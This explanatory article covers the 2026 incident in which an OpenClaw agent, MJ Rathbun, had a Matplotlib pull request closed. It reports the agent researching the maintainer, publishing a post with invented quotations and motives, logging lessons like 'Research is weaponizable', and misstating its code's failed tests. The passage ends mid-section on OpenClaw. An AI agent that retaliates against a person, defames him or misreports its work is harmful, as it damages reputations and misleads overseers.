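# The MJ Rathbun incident: an AI agent's published attack on a Matplotlib maintainer, February 2026

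## What are open-source maintainers, pull requests and AI agents?

The MJ Rathbun incident was a dispute in February 2026 between an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools) and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run Matplotlib, a widely used free plotting library for the Python programming language. On February 10, the agent, called MJ Rathbun, offered a change to make Matplotlib faster, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*. Shambaugh rejected the change. On February 11, the agent published a blog post that named him and attributed the rejection to prejudice and insecurity. An apology followed, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted the next day. Nobody yet knew who had set up the agent or how closely that person was directing it.

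### Matplotlib and the people who look after it

Matplotlib is open-source software, so its source code is public and anyone may use it, alter it or propose changes to it. Scientists and analysts use it to draw charts. Shambaugh put its downloads at about 130 million a month in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts about the affair on a personal site, The Shamblog. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is not a count of people, but it gives an idea of how many other programs install Matplotlib as a component. A faulty or malicious change would reach many of those programs with the next release. Shambaugh therefore borrowed the term "supply-chain gatekeeper" from computer security to describe someone who decides what code enters software that many other programs depend on.

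Such a person is usually called a maintainer. Maintainers review changes proposed by other people and accept or refuse them, often without pay. Matplotlib has 44 active maintainers with the right to accept changes, according to a profile by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source work. Most projects have only one, according to lecture slides by Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, a data-transfer tool that runs inside a very wide range of devices. He adds that many projects are a spare-time hobby and that many maintainers struggle with burnout.

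Shambaugh is an engineer who volunteers on Matplotlib on the side. In an interview with Weiss for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (2026), an article in a magazine for actuaries, Shambaugh said the reasons were a wish to give back to science by building its infrastructure and the company of other developers and newcomers, at least "when we get [to work with] real people".

### From issue to merge

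Matplotlib's developers work on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store code and discuss it in public. A change often starts as an issue, which is a note describing a bug or a possible improvement. Maintainers label some of these "good first issue". Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* says such issues are well documented, do not need "urgent resolution" and require no deep knowledge of the library's internals. Contributors claim an issue by opening a pull request, rather than being assigned one.

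To propose a change, a contributor makes a personal copy of the code, edits and tests it, then opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to pull the edits into the official version. Each pull request has a page that shows the old lines next to the new ones, with a comment thread that anyone can read. Automated tests run on the new code, and then people have to review it.

Under Matplotlib's *Pull request guidelines*, reviewers should check that a change is reasonable, follows the project's coding conventions, updates the documentation where needed, and is more than a matter of style. Two core developers must approve any change to the library's code, to prevent accidental mistakes and keep the project's direction consistent. Documentation changes need only one approval. If everyone is satisfied, a maintainer merges the pull request and the new code becomes part of Matplotlib. Otherwise,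 a maintainer can close it, but the proposal and the whole discussion remain visible.

Reviewers are scarce enough that the guidelines also include an exception. When a code change has one approval but no second reviewer, a core developer may "champion" it by alerting all the other core developers. If nobody asks for another review within a week, the change can be merged with one approval. A developer should champion only one pull request at a time.

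Review is slow because, even when a change passes the tests, a reviewer has to work out what the code does in cases the tests don't cover and whether the project wants to maintain it for years. The *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) of Godot Engine, a free program for building video games, calls review the project's largest bottleneck. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) also points out that the contributor may get the credit for a change, while the maintainer has to look after it.

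Maintainers put up with this for decades because they got something in return. The analyst firm RedMonk, writing in the same month, described an unwritten contract in which maintainers taught contributors, who learned a trade and built up a résumé. Some of those contributors stayed on. Everyone expected a few bad pull requests, but even a bad one took time and effort to write, which kept out most people who were not serious. Generative AI removed that effort. In GitHub's summary, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

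### What turns a language model into an agent

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It continues a given text by producing one likely token at a time. Much of the training text is computer code, so the model can also write code, and further training makes it follow instructions. In the interview with Weiss, Shambaugh said that predicting the next token amounts to taking on a persona that fits the situation and playing the role.

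On its own, a model only returns text. Someone who wants to fix a Matplotlib issue with a chatbot has to copy the issue into the chat window, copy the answer out, and open the pull request by hand. In an agent, software handles these steps. It sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as reading a file, running a program, searching the web or posting to a site. When the model's output contains a call to one of these tools, the software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another call, and this loop can run for hundreds of steps until the model signals that the task is finished or somebody stops it. Since a model retains nothing between sessions, the software also saves notes in files and feeds them back in later as the agent's memory.

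With these tools, an agent can search for open issues, download a project's code, edit it, run the tests, read the error messages, try again and open a pull request from its own GitHub account. It can also use the same tools for things other than code. MJ Rathbun's blog was hosted on GitHub's web-hosting service, where publishing a page means adding a file to a repository, the project folder in which GitHub keeps code. Publishing an article about a maintainer therefore took the agent much the same steps as submitting a patch.

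*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) compares how much several coding agents leave for a human to decide. With GitHub's Copilot, a maintainer assigns an issue to the agent, which writes the code and opens the pull request. Developers start OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code from their own programming tools. Cognition's Devin can explore a body of code and choose its own tasks. The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing to researchers, describes agentic tools in general as designed to act "without human approval" in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy*. That overstates the independence of products that ask before each command, but it fits the way many people used OpenClaw, the free software behind MJ Rathbun, which runs an agent on its owner's machine. According to The Shamblog, people were starting these agents and coming back a week later to see what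 they had done.

Software researchers often call an agent "autonomous" if it can write and submit a change without step-by-step help, even when a developer has just asked for that change. In the argument over MJ Rathbun, the word is used more narrowly, for an action that the operator, the person who set up and ran the agent, did not instruct, review or approve.

### AI contributions before February 2026

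Maintainers were complaining about machine-written submissions, soon nicknamed "AI slop", two years before the incident. RedMonk describes the typical submission as the work of somebody who pastes a GitHub issue into ChatGPT and submits the output without checking that it works. The best-documented early case is curl, which ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report security flaws. Stenberg began objecting to AI-generated reports in January 2024. By the middle of 2025 Stenberg classed about a fifth of all submissions as slop, and only 5% of that year's reports identified a real vulnerability. A checkbox asking people to disclose their use of AI did not help. In January 2026, after seven reports arrived in sixteen hours and none identified a vulnerability, Stenberg ended the bounty, which had paid out $86,000 over six years.

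Jeff Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, put curl's earlier share of useful reports at 15% and blamed AI slop for the whole fall to 5%. But if slop made up a fifth of the submissions, removing it would raise the useful share only from 5% to a little over 6%. Either a lot of AI-written material wasn't labelled as slop, or people were also sending in weaker reports of their own. A bounty also attracts people who want the money, which few pull requests offer.

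Pull requests also rose, by most accounts steeply towards the end of 2025. The drawing tool Excalidraw received twice as many in the fourth quarter as in the third. *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Andrew Nesbitt's sardonic timeline of AI's effects on open source, records that maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines in November. On January 15, 2026, Steve Ruiz, founder of the drawing software tldraw, announced that the project would automatically close every pull request from outside contributors. He conceded in the announcement, quoted in Open Source Ready's *Death by a Thousand AI Pull Requests*, that some of the AI-written submissions were "formally correct".

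In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) said that tldraw already accepted AI-written code and that arguments about how to detect it missed the point. According to RedMonk, Ruiz had contributed to the problem by using AI scripts to turn hasty notes into issues, some of which were wrong. Outsiders then fed those issues to their own AI tools, which produced pull requests for problems that did not exist. Good first issues were especially vulnerable. Craig McLuckie, who runs the software company Stacklok, told RedMonk that they used to attract ambitious young engineers but now attracted a lot of low-quality AI code in less than 24 hours.

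Xavier Portilla Edo, who works on the AI software kit Genkit, estimated that one in ten AI-generated pull requests was legitimate, according to Julien Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. Shambaugh told Weiss that the amount of slop at Matplotlib had grown to at least "several times" its old level. Each figure is one developer's impression, but researchers have counted the pull requests that coding agents wrote. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found 456,535 by July 2025, about nine in ten of them from Codex, which OpenAI had released that May. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a later version of the same dataset, contains 932,791 across 116,211 repositories.

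Those totals are a poor measure of what maintainers had to deal with. They leave out code that a person pasted from a chatbot, because the researchers recognised an agent's work by its account name, labels or other traces that the product leaves behind. They also overstate the burden, because very little of the counted work went to well-known projects. In the July 2025 data, repositories with at least 500 stars (bookmarks for projects that GitHub users like) received 7,122 of the pull requests, less than 2%. Most of the rest probably came from developers using an agent on their own code, where no stranger had to review the result.

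Maintainers also faced pressure from sources other than AI. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) reported record numbers of new developers, many of them unsure how to take part, and a widening gap between participants and the maintainers who feel responsible for a project. Some AI-assisted work was useful. Stenberg welcomed a long list of possible flaws that the researcher Joshua Rogers had found with AI tools, which led to fifty fixes in curl. Unlike the people who sent slop, Rogers had used judgement before sending anything.

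Until about the end of 2025, a person was nearly always involved, even if only to paste in the AI's output. Nesbitt reports that on Christmas Day autonomous agents sent unsolicited emails to several well-known programmers, including Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, as "random acts of kindness". According to The Shamblog, agents acting entirely on their own first appeared at Matplotlib in the weeks before the incident, and their numbers picked up with the release of OpenClaw and of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January. They were still a minority in March 2026, when Shambaugh told Weiss that most of the slop came from people directing chatbots or agents.

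A careless human contributor can read a reviewer's comments, learn from them and perhaps come back with better work, but when an agent working alone submits the code, there may be nobody who reads the reply. When MJ Rathbun submitted its pull request, Matplotlib already required any new code to have a human in the loop who could demonstrate an understanding of it.

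## Why did Matplotlib close the agent's pull request?

Shambaugh closed pull request 31132 because an AI agent had submitted it for an issue that the project was keeping for people. In his closing comment, reproduced on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, he wrote that the contributor's website described an OpenClaw agent and that, according to an earlier discussion, "this issue is intended for human contributors". He gave no technical reason. The GitHub account behind the pull request, crabby-rathbun, was ten days old.

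### The speed-up that Shambaugh had found

The pull request addressed issue 31130, which Shambaugh had written. To draw a line, Matplotlib has to combine a list of x-coordinates and a list of y-coordinates into a table of points. It can do this with column_stack, a function in NumPy, the Python library for numerical arrays that Matplotlib depends on. Shambaugh had noticed that another NumPy function, vstack, followed by a transpose (a swap of rows and columns), could produce the same table faster. He timed both methods and described the replacement in the issue, which was labeled "Good first issue". Willison called the change a "minor potential performance improvement".

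Nimble, a commenter on the discussion site Lemmy, compared the agent's description of its pull request with the issue and found that the agent had copied its benchmark figures from the issue. The times below are in microseconds (millionths of a second) per call. Broadcasting is NumPy's method of repeating a smaller array to match a larger one.

| Test | column_stack | vstack, transposed | Time saved | Cut in time | Gain in speed |
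|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without broadcasting | 20.63 | 13.18 | 7.45 | 36% | 57% |
| With broadcasting | 36.47 | 27.67 | 8.80 | 24% | 32% |

The widely reported 36 percent is the reduction in running time in the more favourable test. The agent's description called this "36% faster", which understated the improvement. As nimble pointed out, an operation that takes 36 percent less time runs about 57 percent faster. Shambaugh had run the benchmarks, although Longterm Wiki credits them to the pull request.

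The gain is tiny in absolute terms, since a program would have to make about 134,000 of these calls to save one second. In *The Agentic Smack-Down*, Joe Fuqua, who works on AI systems at the American bank Truist, put the saving at perhaps 25 microseconds per call. That is around three times the benchmark figure, but he still thought the change itself did not matter.

### Why the replacement works, and where it fails

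The documentation in NumPy's source file *shape base* illustrates vstack with two short arrays, a = 1, 2, 3 and b = 4, 5, 6. The same pair shows why the replacement works:

```
column_stack(a, b)    vstack(a, b)    vstack(a, b), transposed

1  4                  1  2  3         1  4
2  5                  4  5  6         2  5
3  6                                  3  6
```

The first and last tables are identical, but NumPy writes them to memory differently. It normally stores a table row by row, so column_stack has to alternate between the two inputs, writing 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. With vstack, NumPy copies 1, 2, 3 as one block and then 4, 5, 6 as another, which is quicker. The transpose copies nothing and only changes the order in which NumPy reads the same memory. However, the numbers are now stored in a different order, so if a later step needs them row by row, NumPy has to rearrange them and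 some of the time saved is lost.

The two methods are interchangeable only when both inputs are simple lists, and the agent's changes failed Matplotlib's automated tests almost immediately because of this. The agent described the work in MJ Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution*, a blog post dated February 10, before the dispute. It had written a script that replaced all 52 uses of column_stack across 20 files, then opened the pull request without running the tests on its own copy.

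One of the failures occurred where Matplotlib was adding a list of 19 zeros to a table of 19 rows and 3 columns. column_stack adds the zeros as a fourth column, but vstack tries to add them as a new row. NumPy raises an error because that row would have 19 numbers and the existing rows have 3. The agent reduced its change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

Its post then listed three cases as lessons for the future, and one of them is wrong. According to the agent, the replacement is also safe when both inputs are two-dimensional tables. Take A with the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, and B with the rows 5, 6 and 7, 8:

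```
column_stack(A, B)    vstack(A, B), transposed

1  2  5  6            1  3  5  7
3  4  7  8            2  4  6  8
```

The tables have the same shape but different contents. In general, the transposed version flips each input across its diagonal, so the results agree only if both inputs are symmetric. If the inputs aren't square, the shape is wrong too. Square inputs are more dangerous because NumPy raises no error and the program continues with scrambled data.

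Rathbun's post doesn't list the nine replacements, so it doesn't show whether the false rule affected any of them, though the passing tests suggest that it didn't. The agent's description of the pull request mentioned three replacements in three files, although four files had changed. Fuqua judged the code "by all accounts, fine", and neither he nor nimble identified an error in it. The agent's explanations were less reliable, which matters because Matplotlib's rule on AI concerned explanation as well as code.

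### What the rule required

Matplotlib had a written rule on generative AI at least six months before the incident. It appears in the contributing guide for version 3.10.5, which was released on July 31, 2025, according to Matplotlib's *GitHub statistics for 3.10.5 (Jul 31, 2025)* (2025). The rule required anyone using AI as an aid to "fully understand the proposed changes" and be able to explain why they were correct and an improvement. Contributors were also supposed to "be wary" of posting AI output as comments.

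Matplotlib turned that warning into a prohibition in a later version of its guide. It also asked contributors to add value from their own competence, because feeding input to an AI and posting the result did not help the project. To protect its core developers' time, Matplotlib reserved the right to "rigorously reject" low-value contributions that appeared to be AI-generated.

None of this mentions agents. Matplotlib's policy included a sentence about them by February 23, 2026, when Matteo Golin proposed that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt the policy word for word. The text he pasted into the NuttX mailing list strictly forbade posting AI-generated content to issues or pull requests through bots or agents, and warned of bans and reports to GitHub. Matplotlib could have added the sentence shortly before the incident or because of it.

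The rule that certainly applied on February 10 was therefore the one about understanding. Shambaugh summarised it as requiring a human in the loop, a fair reading that goes slightly beyond the wording. Whoever wrote it had in mind a person using AI as an aid, and didn't provide for an AI agent contributing on its own. Shambaugh more or less acknowledged this on GitHub, writing that the community had been entirely human until a few weeks earlier and had designed its policies accordingly.

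Matplotlib has since closed the gap. The guide for version 3.11.0, which Matplotlib (2026) dates to June 11, lists bots and agents that interact directly with the project among the unacceptable uses of AI. It also lists using AI to solve a problem that the contributor couldn't have solved without it. Contributors may use AI to understand existing code or to get ideas for a solution.

When Golin proposed the stricter wording for NuttX, Jehudi objected on the mailing list that a ban on automated posting went too far, because a person might write the code and use AI only to explain it to reviewers, especially if English was not their first language. Jehudi wanted to ban people only for low-value submissions. Matplotlib's June guide partly addresses this concern by allowing AI translation and proofreading, as long as the result stays close to the contributor's own words.

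### Why Shambaugh had left the fix undone

Shambaugh spent longer writing up issue 31130 than he would have spent making the change himself. In the second of his posts on The Shamblog, he explained that he had found the improvement, run the benchmarks and described the solution so that a beginner could do the last and easiest part. A "good first issue" gives a newcomer a low-risk task whose result they can be proud of, with maintainers available to help. The extra time is worthwhile if the newcomer stays with the project.

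Matplotlib also puts considerable effort into helping new contributors in other ways. Its guide describes a monthly meeting for them and a private chat room where beginners can ask core developers to look over a change before they submit it. The guide also suggested that contributors choose tasks they could finish independently in one to two weeks.

The agent needed far less time than that. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and only one item, number 31131, came between Shambaugh's issue and the agent's pull request. Since opening a pull request claims the issue and Matplotlib may close duplicates, an agent that responds this fast takes the exercise away from the beginners it was written for. Leaving the pull request open would have had much the same effect.

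The agent was arguably a beginner too. Its February 10 post listed what it had learned and said it planned to look for more good first issues "to build experience with open-source workflows". Its saved notes might have carried some of those lessons into its later work, but they would also have included the false rule about two-dimensional tables, and Matplotlib had no reason to expect the agent to become a colleague. Shambaugh called the effort "wasted on ephemeral AI agents", and the agent's plan to take on more such issues would have wasted more of it.

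At the time of the incident, the guide described good first issues only as particularly suited to new contributors. The restriction to humans was in the discussion under issue 31130. Shambaugh told the agent on GitHub that reading those comments, or the project's guidelines, would have shown it why Matplotlib was not accepting AI contributions on that issue. Matplotlib's June guide states the restriction explicitly. Good first issues exist to bring in newcomers who may stay, and the project will close AI-generated pull requests for them.

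### The replies on GitHub

The agent responded to the closure with two comments linking to the February 11 post. A core member of the project replied, "Oooh. AI agents are now doing personal takedowns. What a world." Others replied at length, treating the agent as a contributor they might persuade.

Tim Hoffmann, another core member, gave the reason that applies beyond this issue. "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code," he wrote, as quoted by Fuqua. GitHub made the same point about open source in general that month. Matplotlib's policy addresses the imbalance by requiring a person to check AI-written code before submitting it, so that the contributor does the first review. As far as the maintainers could tell, nobody had checked MJ Rathbun's code before it was submitted.

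Shambaugh replied in a conciliatory tone, offering the agent "grace" and hoping for the same in return. He wrote that running speed was one consideration among several, including the burden of review, trust, communication and the health of the community. He called a public accusation of prejudice a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request, and suggested that a contributor who disagreed should first ask for an explanation. Such an attack would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how an unprecedented situation would develop. He also asked agents to stay out of the maintainers' ongoing debate about AI policy, and expected the policy to change as AI became more capable and reliable.

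One of Shambaugh's arguments has little bearing on this case. He wrote that many tasks need a person to judge the result, because Matplotlib makes pictures for people and human vision works very differently from the way AI models process images. That is a good reason to have a person review changes to colours or layout. But a correct replacement of column_stack does not change the picture, and Shambaugh acknowledged that many maintenance tasks do not affect the visual output.

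### "Judge the code, not the coder"

The agent objected to the closure, arguing that a project should assess a contribution on its merits, whoever made it. It summed this up as "Judge the code, not the coder" and expanded on the argument in a further blog post, MJ Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). The agent reported finding at least seven performance improvements by Shambaugh that Matplotlib had merged, and complained, "his 25% speedup merged, my 36% speedup closed".

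This is poor evidence of hypocrisy. The two percentages refer to different operations, and a 25 percent cut in a slow operation can save far more time than a 36 percent cut in one that takes 20 microseconds. Shambaugh had also found the 36 percent improvement himself, and had declined to make the change for the same reason he did not want the agent to make it.

The principle is stronger than the agent's use of it. Open-source projects regularly take code from strangers, some known only by a nickname, and a correct improvement helps users whoever wrote it. Shambaugh later disclosed that Matplotlib would not have merged the change anyway, because the maintainers had decided in further discussion that the gain was "too fragile / machine-specific" to be worth the effort. Speed-ups of this kind depend on how a particular computer moves data through its memory, so they can shrink or vanish on another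 one. After this disclosure, a reader called John made a sharper version of the objection in the comments on The Shamblog. He argued that a human who had done the work would also have been angry about the wasted time, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the conflict by refusing the change on performance grounds.

John was right about the issue. Shambaugh had offered it to beginners as a small improvement with a real effect, but the effect turned out not to be worthwhile. A human newcomer would have gained some practice, but their code would not have been merged. Another commenter, Iori, replied that this was still a difference, because the pull request failed on both the rules and the code, and a person could at least have learned from feedback on the code.

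The suggestion that Matplotlib should have rejected the pull request on technical grounds is less convincing, because the technical reason emerged only in later discussion. To find it before closing the pull request, a maintainer would have had to investigate the change properly, and the policy exists to spare maintainers that work. A technical rejection would also have left the agent free to claim the next "good first issue". It might have prevented the February 11 post, which was mostly about the agent's identity, but nobody can know how the agent would have reacted.

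Fuqua answers the slogan by pointing out that after a merge, somebody has to explain what the code was meant to do and deal with it if it causes a subtle problem three releases later. A reviewer who accepts a change partly relies on the contributor to be there, and an agent without a known owner gives no such assurance. This argument is good for large or intricate changes but weaker for nine short replacements, since any maintainer could reverse them in minutes, and plenty of human contributors also disappear after one patch. Matplotlib's better reasons for closing this pull request were the purpose of the issue and the effort of reviewing what agents can produce.

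A rule that depends on who wrote the code is hard to enforce when an agent can hide what it is. Shambaugh could apply the rule because MJ Rathbun's website described it as an OpenClaw agent. Fuqua expects most later agents to use accounts with plausible human histories and no such notice, and those agents would get the review that MJ Rathbun was refused. Matplotlib's current pull request template asks contributors whether and how they used AI, but this works only if they answer honestly.

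## What did the agent publish about Shambaugh, and was it accurate?

MJ Rathbun published three posts about the closed pull request, all dated February 11: an attack on Shambaugh, an account of how it had carried out the attack, and an apology. In the attack, the agent correctly reported that Shambaugh had closed the pull request because an AI agent had submitted it, and that he had not reviewed the code first. But it left out the facts that explained his decision and made up thoughts for him.

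### From the closure to the apology

Published accounts date the incident differently because they start from different events. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, gives February 11, the date of the attack. It also quotes an article from the technology news site The Register that opens with the rejection on February 10. Shambaugh published his own account on February 12.

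| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, February 10 | The agent opens pull request 31132 and blogs about it. Shambaugh closes it. |
| Wednesday, February 11 (UTC) | The agent publishes its attack and posts a link under the closed pull request. |
| Wednesday, February 11, by the agent's own dating | The agent publishes "Two Hours of War" and the apology. |
| Thursday, February 12, 16:22 UTC (11:22 a.m. in New York) | Shambaugh publishes his first account. |
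| Friday, February 13, morning (time zone not given) | A 59-hour stretch of activity by the agent on GitHub ends. |

The hour of the attack is harder to determine because the agent's blog stamps every post with midnight. Shambaugh used GitHub's activity data to place the attack eight hours into the 59-hour stretch, which began on Tuesday evening, but he gives no time zone on The Shamblog. If he used UTC, the post appeared between roughly 1 and 8 a.m. UTC on Wednesday, which was Tuesday evening or early Wednesday in most of the United States. If he used American time, it appeared several hours later. Either way, the date was February 11 in UTC, which matches the date on the blog.

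The agent opened the pull request during the same stretch, so it published the attack no more than eight hours after the submission. Rathbun put the interval at two hours. The agent's first post about the pull request, written while the request was still open, ended with a plan to wait for a review.

### The February 11 post

The attack, which Shambaugh and most of the press call a "hit piece", is titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story* and is about 1,100 words long. Gatekeeping here means keeping people out of a community without a good reason.

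In the passages that The Shamblog reproduces, the agent first says the closure was not because the code was wrong or bad, or because it had broken anything. It then says Shambaugh had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", and tells readers to let that sink in.

The agent then gives an account of Shambaugh's motives, which it first presents as what it thinks happened but soon states as fact. It says the pull request threatened him, and it invents a quotation from him about what his value would be if AI could optimize code. It says he "lashed out" to protect "his little fiefdom", and it attributes the whole episode to insecurity.

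The agent then turns to the future of AI-assisted development, asking whether "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" should decide who contributes on the basis of prejudice, or whether projects should judge code on its merits and welcome anyone, "human or AI". This is the language of a civil-rights complaint, with AI agents as the excluded group. The question offers only two options, and neither accounts for the reason Shambaugh had given.

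To support its charge of hypocrisy, the agent went through Shambaugh's public record on GitHub. It lists the commands it used under the note "Research the target". They retrieved his profile, the issues and pull requests he had opened on Matplotlib, and the details of the closed pull request, including the comments. The agent concluded that Shambaugh did "the exact same type of work" it had tried to do and was holding it to a different standard.

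According to The Shamblog, the agent also searched beyond GitHub for personal information about Shambaugh and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this". The commands in the agent's own account cover only GitHub, so they don't show where else it looked. It apparently found nothing embarrassing, because Shambaugh went on to ask what an agent could have made him do if there had been "dirt" to find. He was unusually hard to research this way because he had removed his personal information from online data brokers, which collect and sell such details, and had long been careful about what he posted under his real name.

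### True, false, misleading or opinion

The table sets the main accusations against the record on GitHub and the agent's own earlier post.

| The agent's claim | Verdict | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the pull request without finding fault with the code. | True | His closing comment gave no technical reason. |
| He did not close it "because it broke anything". | True but misleading | The first version failed Matplotlib's automated tests. The agent had fixed this before the closure. |
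| He decided that AI agents aren't welcome. | False | His comment concerned one issue, and the general rule on AI belonged to the project. |
| He does the same kind of work himself. | True | By the agent's count, Matplotlib had merged at least seven of his performance improvements. |
| Closing the pull request was therefore hypocritical. | Misleading | He had declined to make this change himself, so that a beginner could. |
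| He hid comments from other bots out of insecurity. | Unsupported as to motive | Maintainers hide comments as routine moderation, so doing so would reveal nothing about his feelings. |
| He felt threatened by AI. | Speculation presented as fact | Nothing he wrote in closing the pull request suggests it. |
| Turning away an AI agent is prejudice. | Opinion | The answer depends on whether a project may consider who is contributing. |

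The post's denial that the code had broken anything could mislead readers. It is correct in the sense that Shambaugh did not cite broken code as his reason for closing the pull request. But a reader would naturally take it to mean that the code had worked from the start, although Rathbun had blamed its own "blind replacement" for failed tests the day before. An honest complaint would have mentioned the failure and said that the revised code passed the tests.

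The claim that AI agents aren't welcome is the closest of the false claims to the truth. Under Matplotlib's rule on AI, maintainers should have refused an unsupervised agent on other issues too. If the agent had written that Matplotlib did not accept unsupervised AI contributions, it would have had a fair basis for an argument. Instead, it described the rule as Shambaugh's personal decision, which made an attack on his character seem relevant.

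Shambaugh was not being hypocritical, because he had followed the same rule he applied to the agent when he left his own discovery for a newcomer. The agent could have found this out, since its search covered issues that Shambaugh had opened on Matplotlib, including issue 31130. Shambaugh complained that the agent had "ignored contextual information", and the best example is that he had opened the issue himself.

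GitHub records can't show whether Shambaugh privately feared losing his place to an automated optimizer, but the agent's theory is hard to reconcile with what he did. He wrote up an optimization, complete with timings, and offered it to strangers, which someone with that fear would be unlikely to do. He also wrote on The Shamblog that he had been experimenting with Claude Code on his own computer before the incident. "Fiefdom" is also a poor description of a project with dozens of maintainers.

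Shambaugh wrote that the post presented "hallucinated details" as truth, meaning false statements that a language model produces as if they were facts. In the last of his four posts on The Shamblog, he calls these errors "obvious". He doesn't list them in either passage, so it isn't clear how many he had in mind. The clearest candidate is the quotation in which he supposedly wonders about his own value. The AI Incident Database records only that the post included claims that Shambaugh "disputed". The evidence supports a firmer judgment in his favour on who wrote the issue and on the reason for the closure.

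### "Two Hours of War"

The agent's second post is a work log. Much like the February 10 post about arrays and failed tests, it has headings for what the agent did, what it learned, what got in its way and what it would do next. One piece of work is headed "Counterattack". Under it, Rathbun reports writing and publishing a "scathing" blog post, linking to "the takedown" from the closed pull request and making it "a permanent public record".

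The agent wrote that it had learned four lessons: some contributors will block AI submissions whatever their technical merit; "Research is weaponizable", because a contributor's history can expose hypocrisy; blog posts permanently document bad behaviour; and it should fight back and not "accept discrimination quietly". A day earlier, its lessons had been to run tests before submitting code and to make smaller changes.

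The obstacles it lists are all technical. The agent had trouble finding GitHub's command-line program on its machine. It saved the attack in two folders to suit two website formats. Its first comment on the pull request contained a faulty link, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. The list does not address whether the accusations were true or whether to put them to Shambaugh before publishing.

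The second post also gives a more flattering account of the code. In it, the agent says it wrote a script "to verify transformation safety" and found three safe places to make the change. It may have written such a script when it revised the work, but the post omits its failed first attempt. Readers who learned of the dispute from this post would have thought Shambaugh had turned away a careful contributor without a hearing.

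The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and, if the "gatekeeping" continued, to consider appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers. That appeal would have been a reasonable first step, but the agent listed it only as a possible step after its public attack. It also intended to keep contributing to open source and to record future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights".

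### What the apology conceded

The agent's third post survives in a copy, Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. In it, the agent admits that it "crossed a line" and that its public response was "personal and unfair". It accepts that it did not uphold Matplotlib's code of conduct, that maintainers have good reasons for limiting contributions, and that it should have asked for clarification. It promises to apologize on the pull request, to read projects' policies before contributing and to keep its responses "focused on the work, not the people".

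In the apology, the agent also explains the closure differently. It no longer blames prejudice and accepts that Matplotlib had reserved the issue for new human contributors. This contradicts the central charge of the first post, though the agent doesn't say so. The agent also wrongly attributes the reservation to Matplotlib's AI policy. At that time the restriction appeared in the discussion under the issue, so reading the policy more carefully, as the agent promised to do, would not have revealed it.

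The agent did not retract any of its specific claims. The word "unfair" might cover the accusation of hypocrisy and the invented thoughts, or only the tone. A person making amends for a published falsehood would normally say which claim was false.

The apology also does not name Shambaugh or link to the attack. It refers only to "a Matplotlib maintainer", whereas the attack has his full name in its title, so anyone searching for him was much more likely to find the attack than the apology. This was close to the harm that worried Shambaugh most. In his first account on The Shamblog, he imagined a future employer asking ChatGPT to review his job application and being told that he is a "prejudiced hypocrite".

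The attack stayed online after the apology. The agent could have removed the post, since it could edit its own website and had already deleted a GitHub comment because of a bad link. One reason to leave it up was that deletion would have destroyed evidence, and Shambaugh later asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record. A correction at the top of the post would have protected the record and his reputation, but the agent's list of next steps did not include one.

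### Does the apology reveal the agent's aims?

Shambaugh argues on his blog, The Shamblog, that an apology with no further attacks doesn't fit a trolling motive, and that leaving the first post online suggests no operator was present. Both inferences are weak. A troll might apologize to keep the story going, or because the joke had gone too far. And the operator later claimed that when the agent reported the negative reaction on GitHub, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". If that is true, the operator knew about the dispute and the post stayed up anyway.

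That message could also explain the apology, as could Shambaugh's reply on GitHub, which the apology follows closely. The agent gave "review burden, community goals, and trust" as the reasons for limits on contributions, similar to his own list, and repeated his advice to ask for an explanation first. A language model can respond to a courteous rebuke with an apology without any lasting change in the agent's behavior. The wider outcry is a less likely cause because the apology's web address contains the date February 11. If that date is right, the apology appeared hours before Shambaugh told the story on his blog.

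The agent produced two nearly opposite sets of lessons within about a day, so its conduct is better evidence of any settled aims than either set is. On February 12, Willison observed that the agent had apologized but was "still running riot" across other open-source projects and blogging about it. The following week, The Shamblog reported that the agent was still trying to submit code.

The only aim the agent kept through both the attack and the apology was getting code into open-source projects. It may have written both posts for that purpose, first to pressure a maintainer and then to repair relations when pressure failed. Or it may have written an indignant reply to a refusal and a contrite one to criticism, with no plan connecting them. We would expect the apology in either case.

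## How did OpenClaw and Moltbook make the agent possible?

OpenClaw gave MJ Rathbun a connection to a language model, a timer, the ability to run commands on a computer, and a set of text files that served as its personality and memory. With these, the agent could read a comment on GitHub, write about it and publish the result while its operator was doing something else. Moltbook mattered less. It drew attention to OpenClaw around the time the operator set up the agent, and the agent spent some time there early on.

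### A weekend project

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. He first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, after the way a lobster sheds its shell to grow, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Unlike a chatbot, it was "always on" (Fortune, 2026) and did not wait for a prompt.

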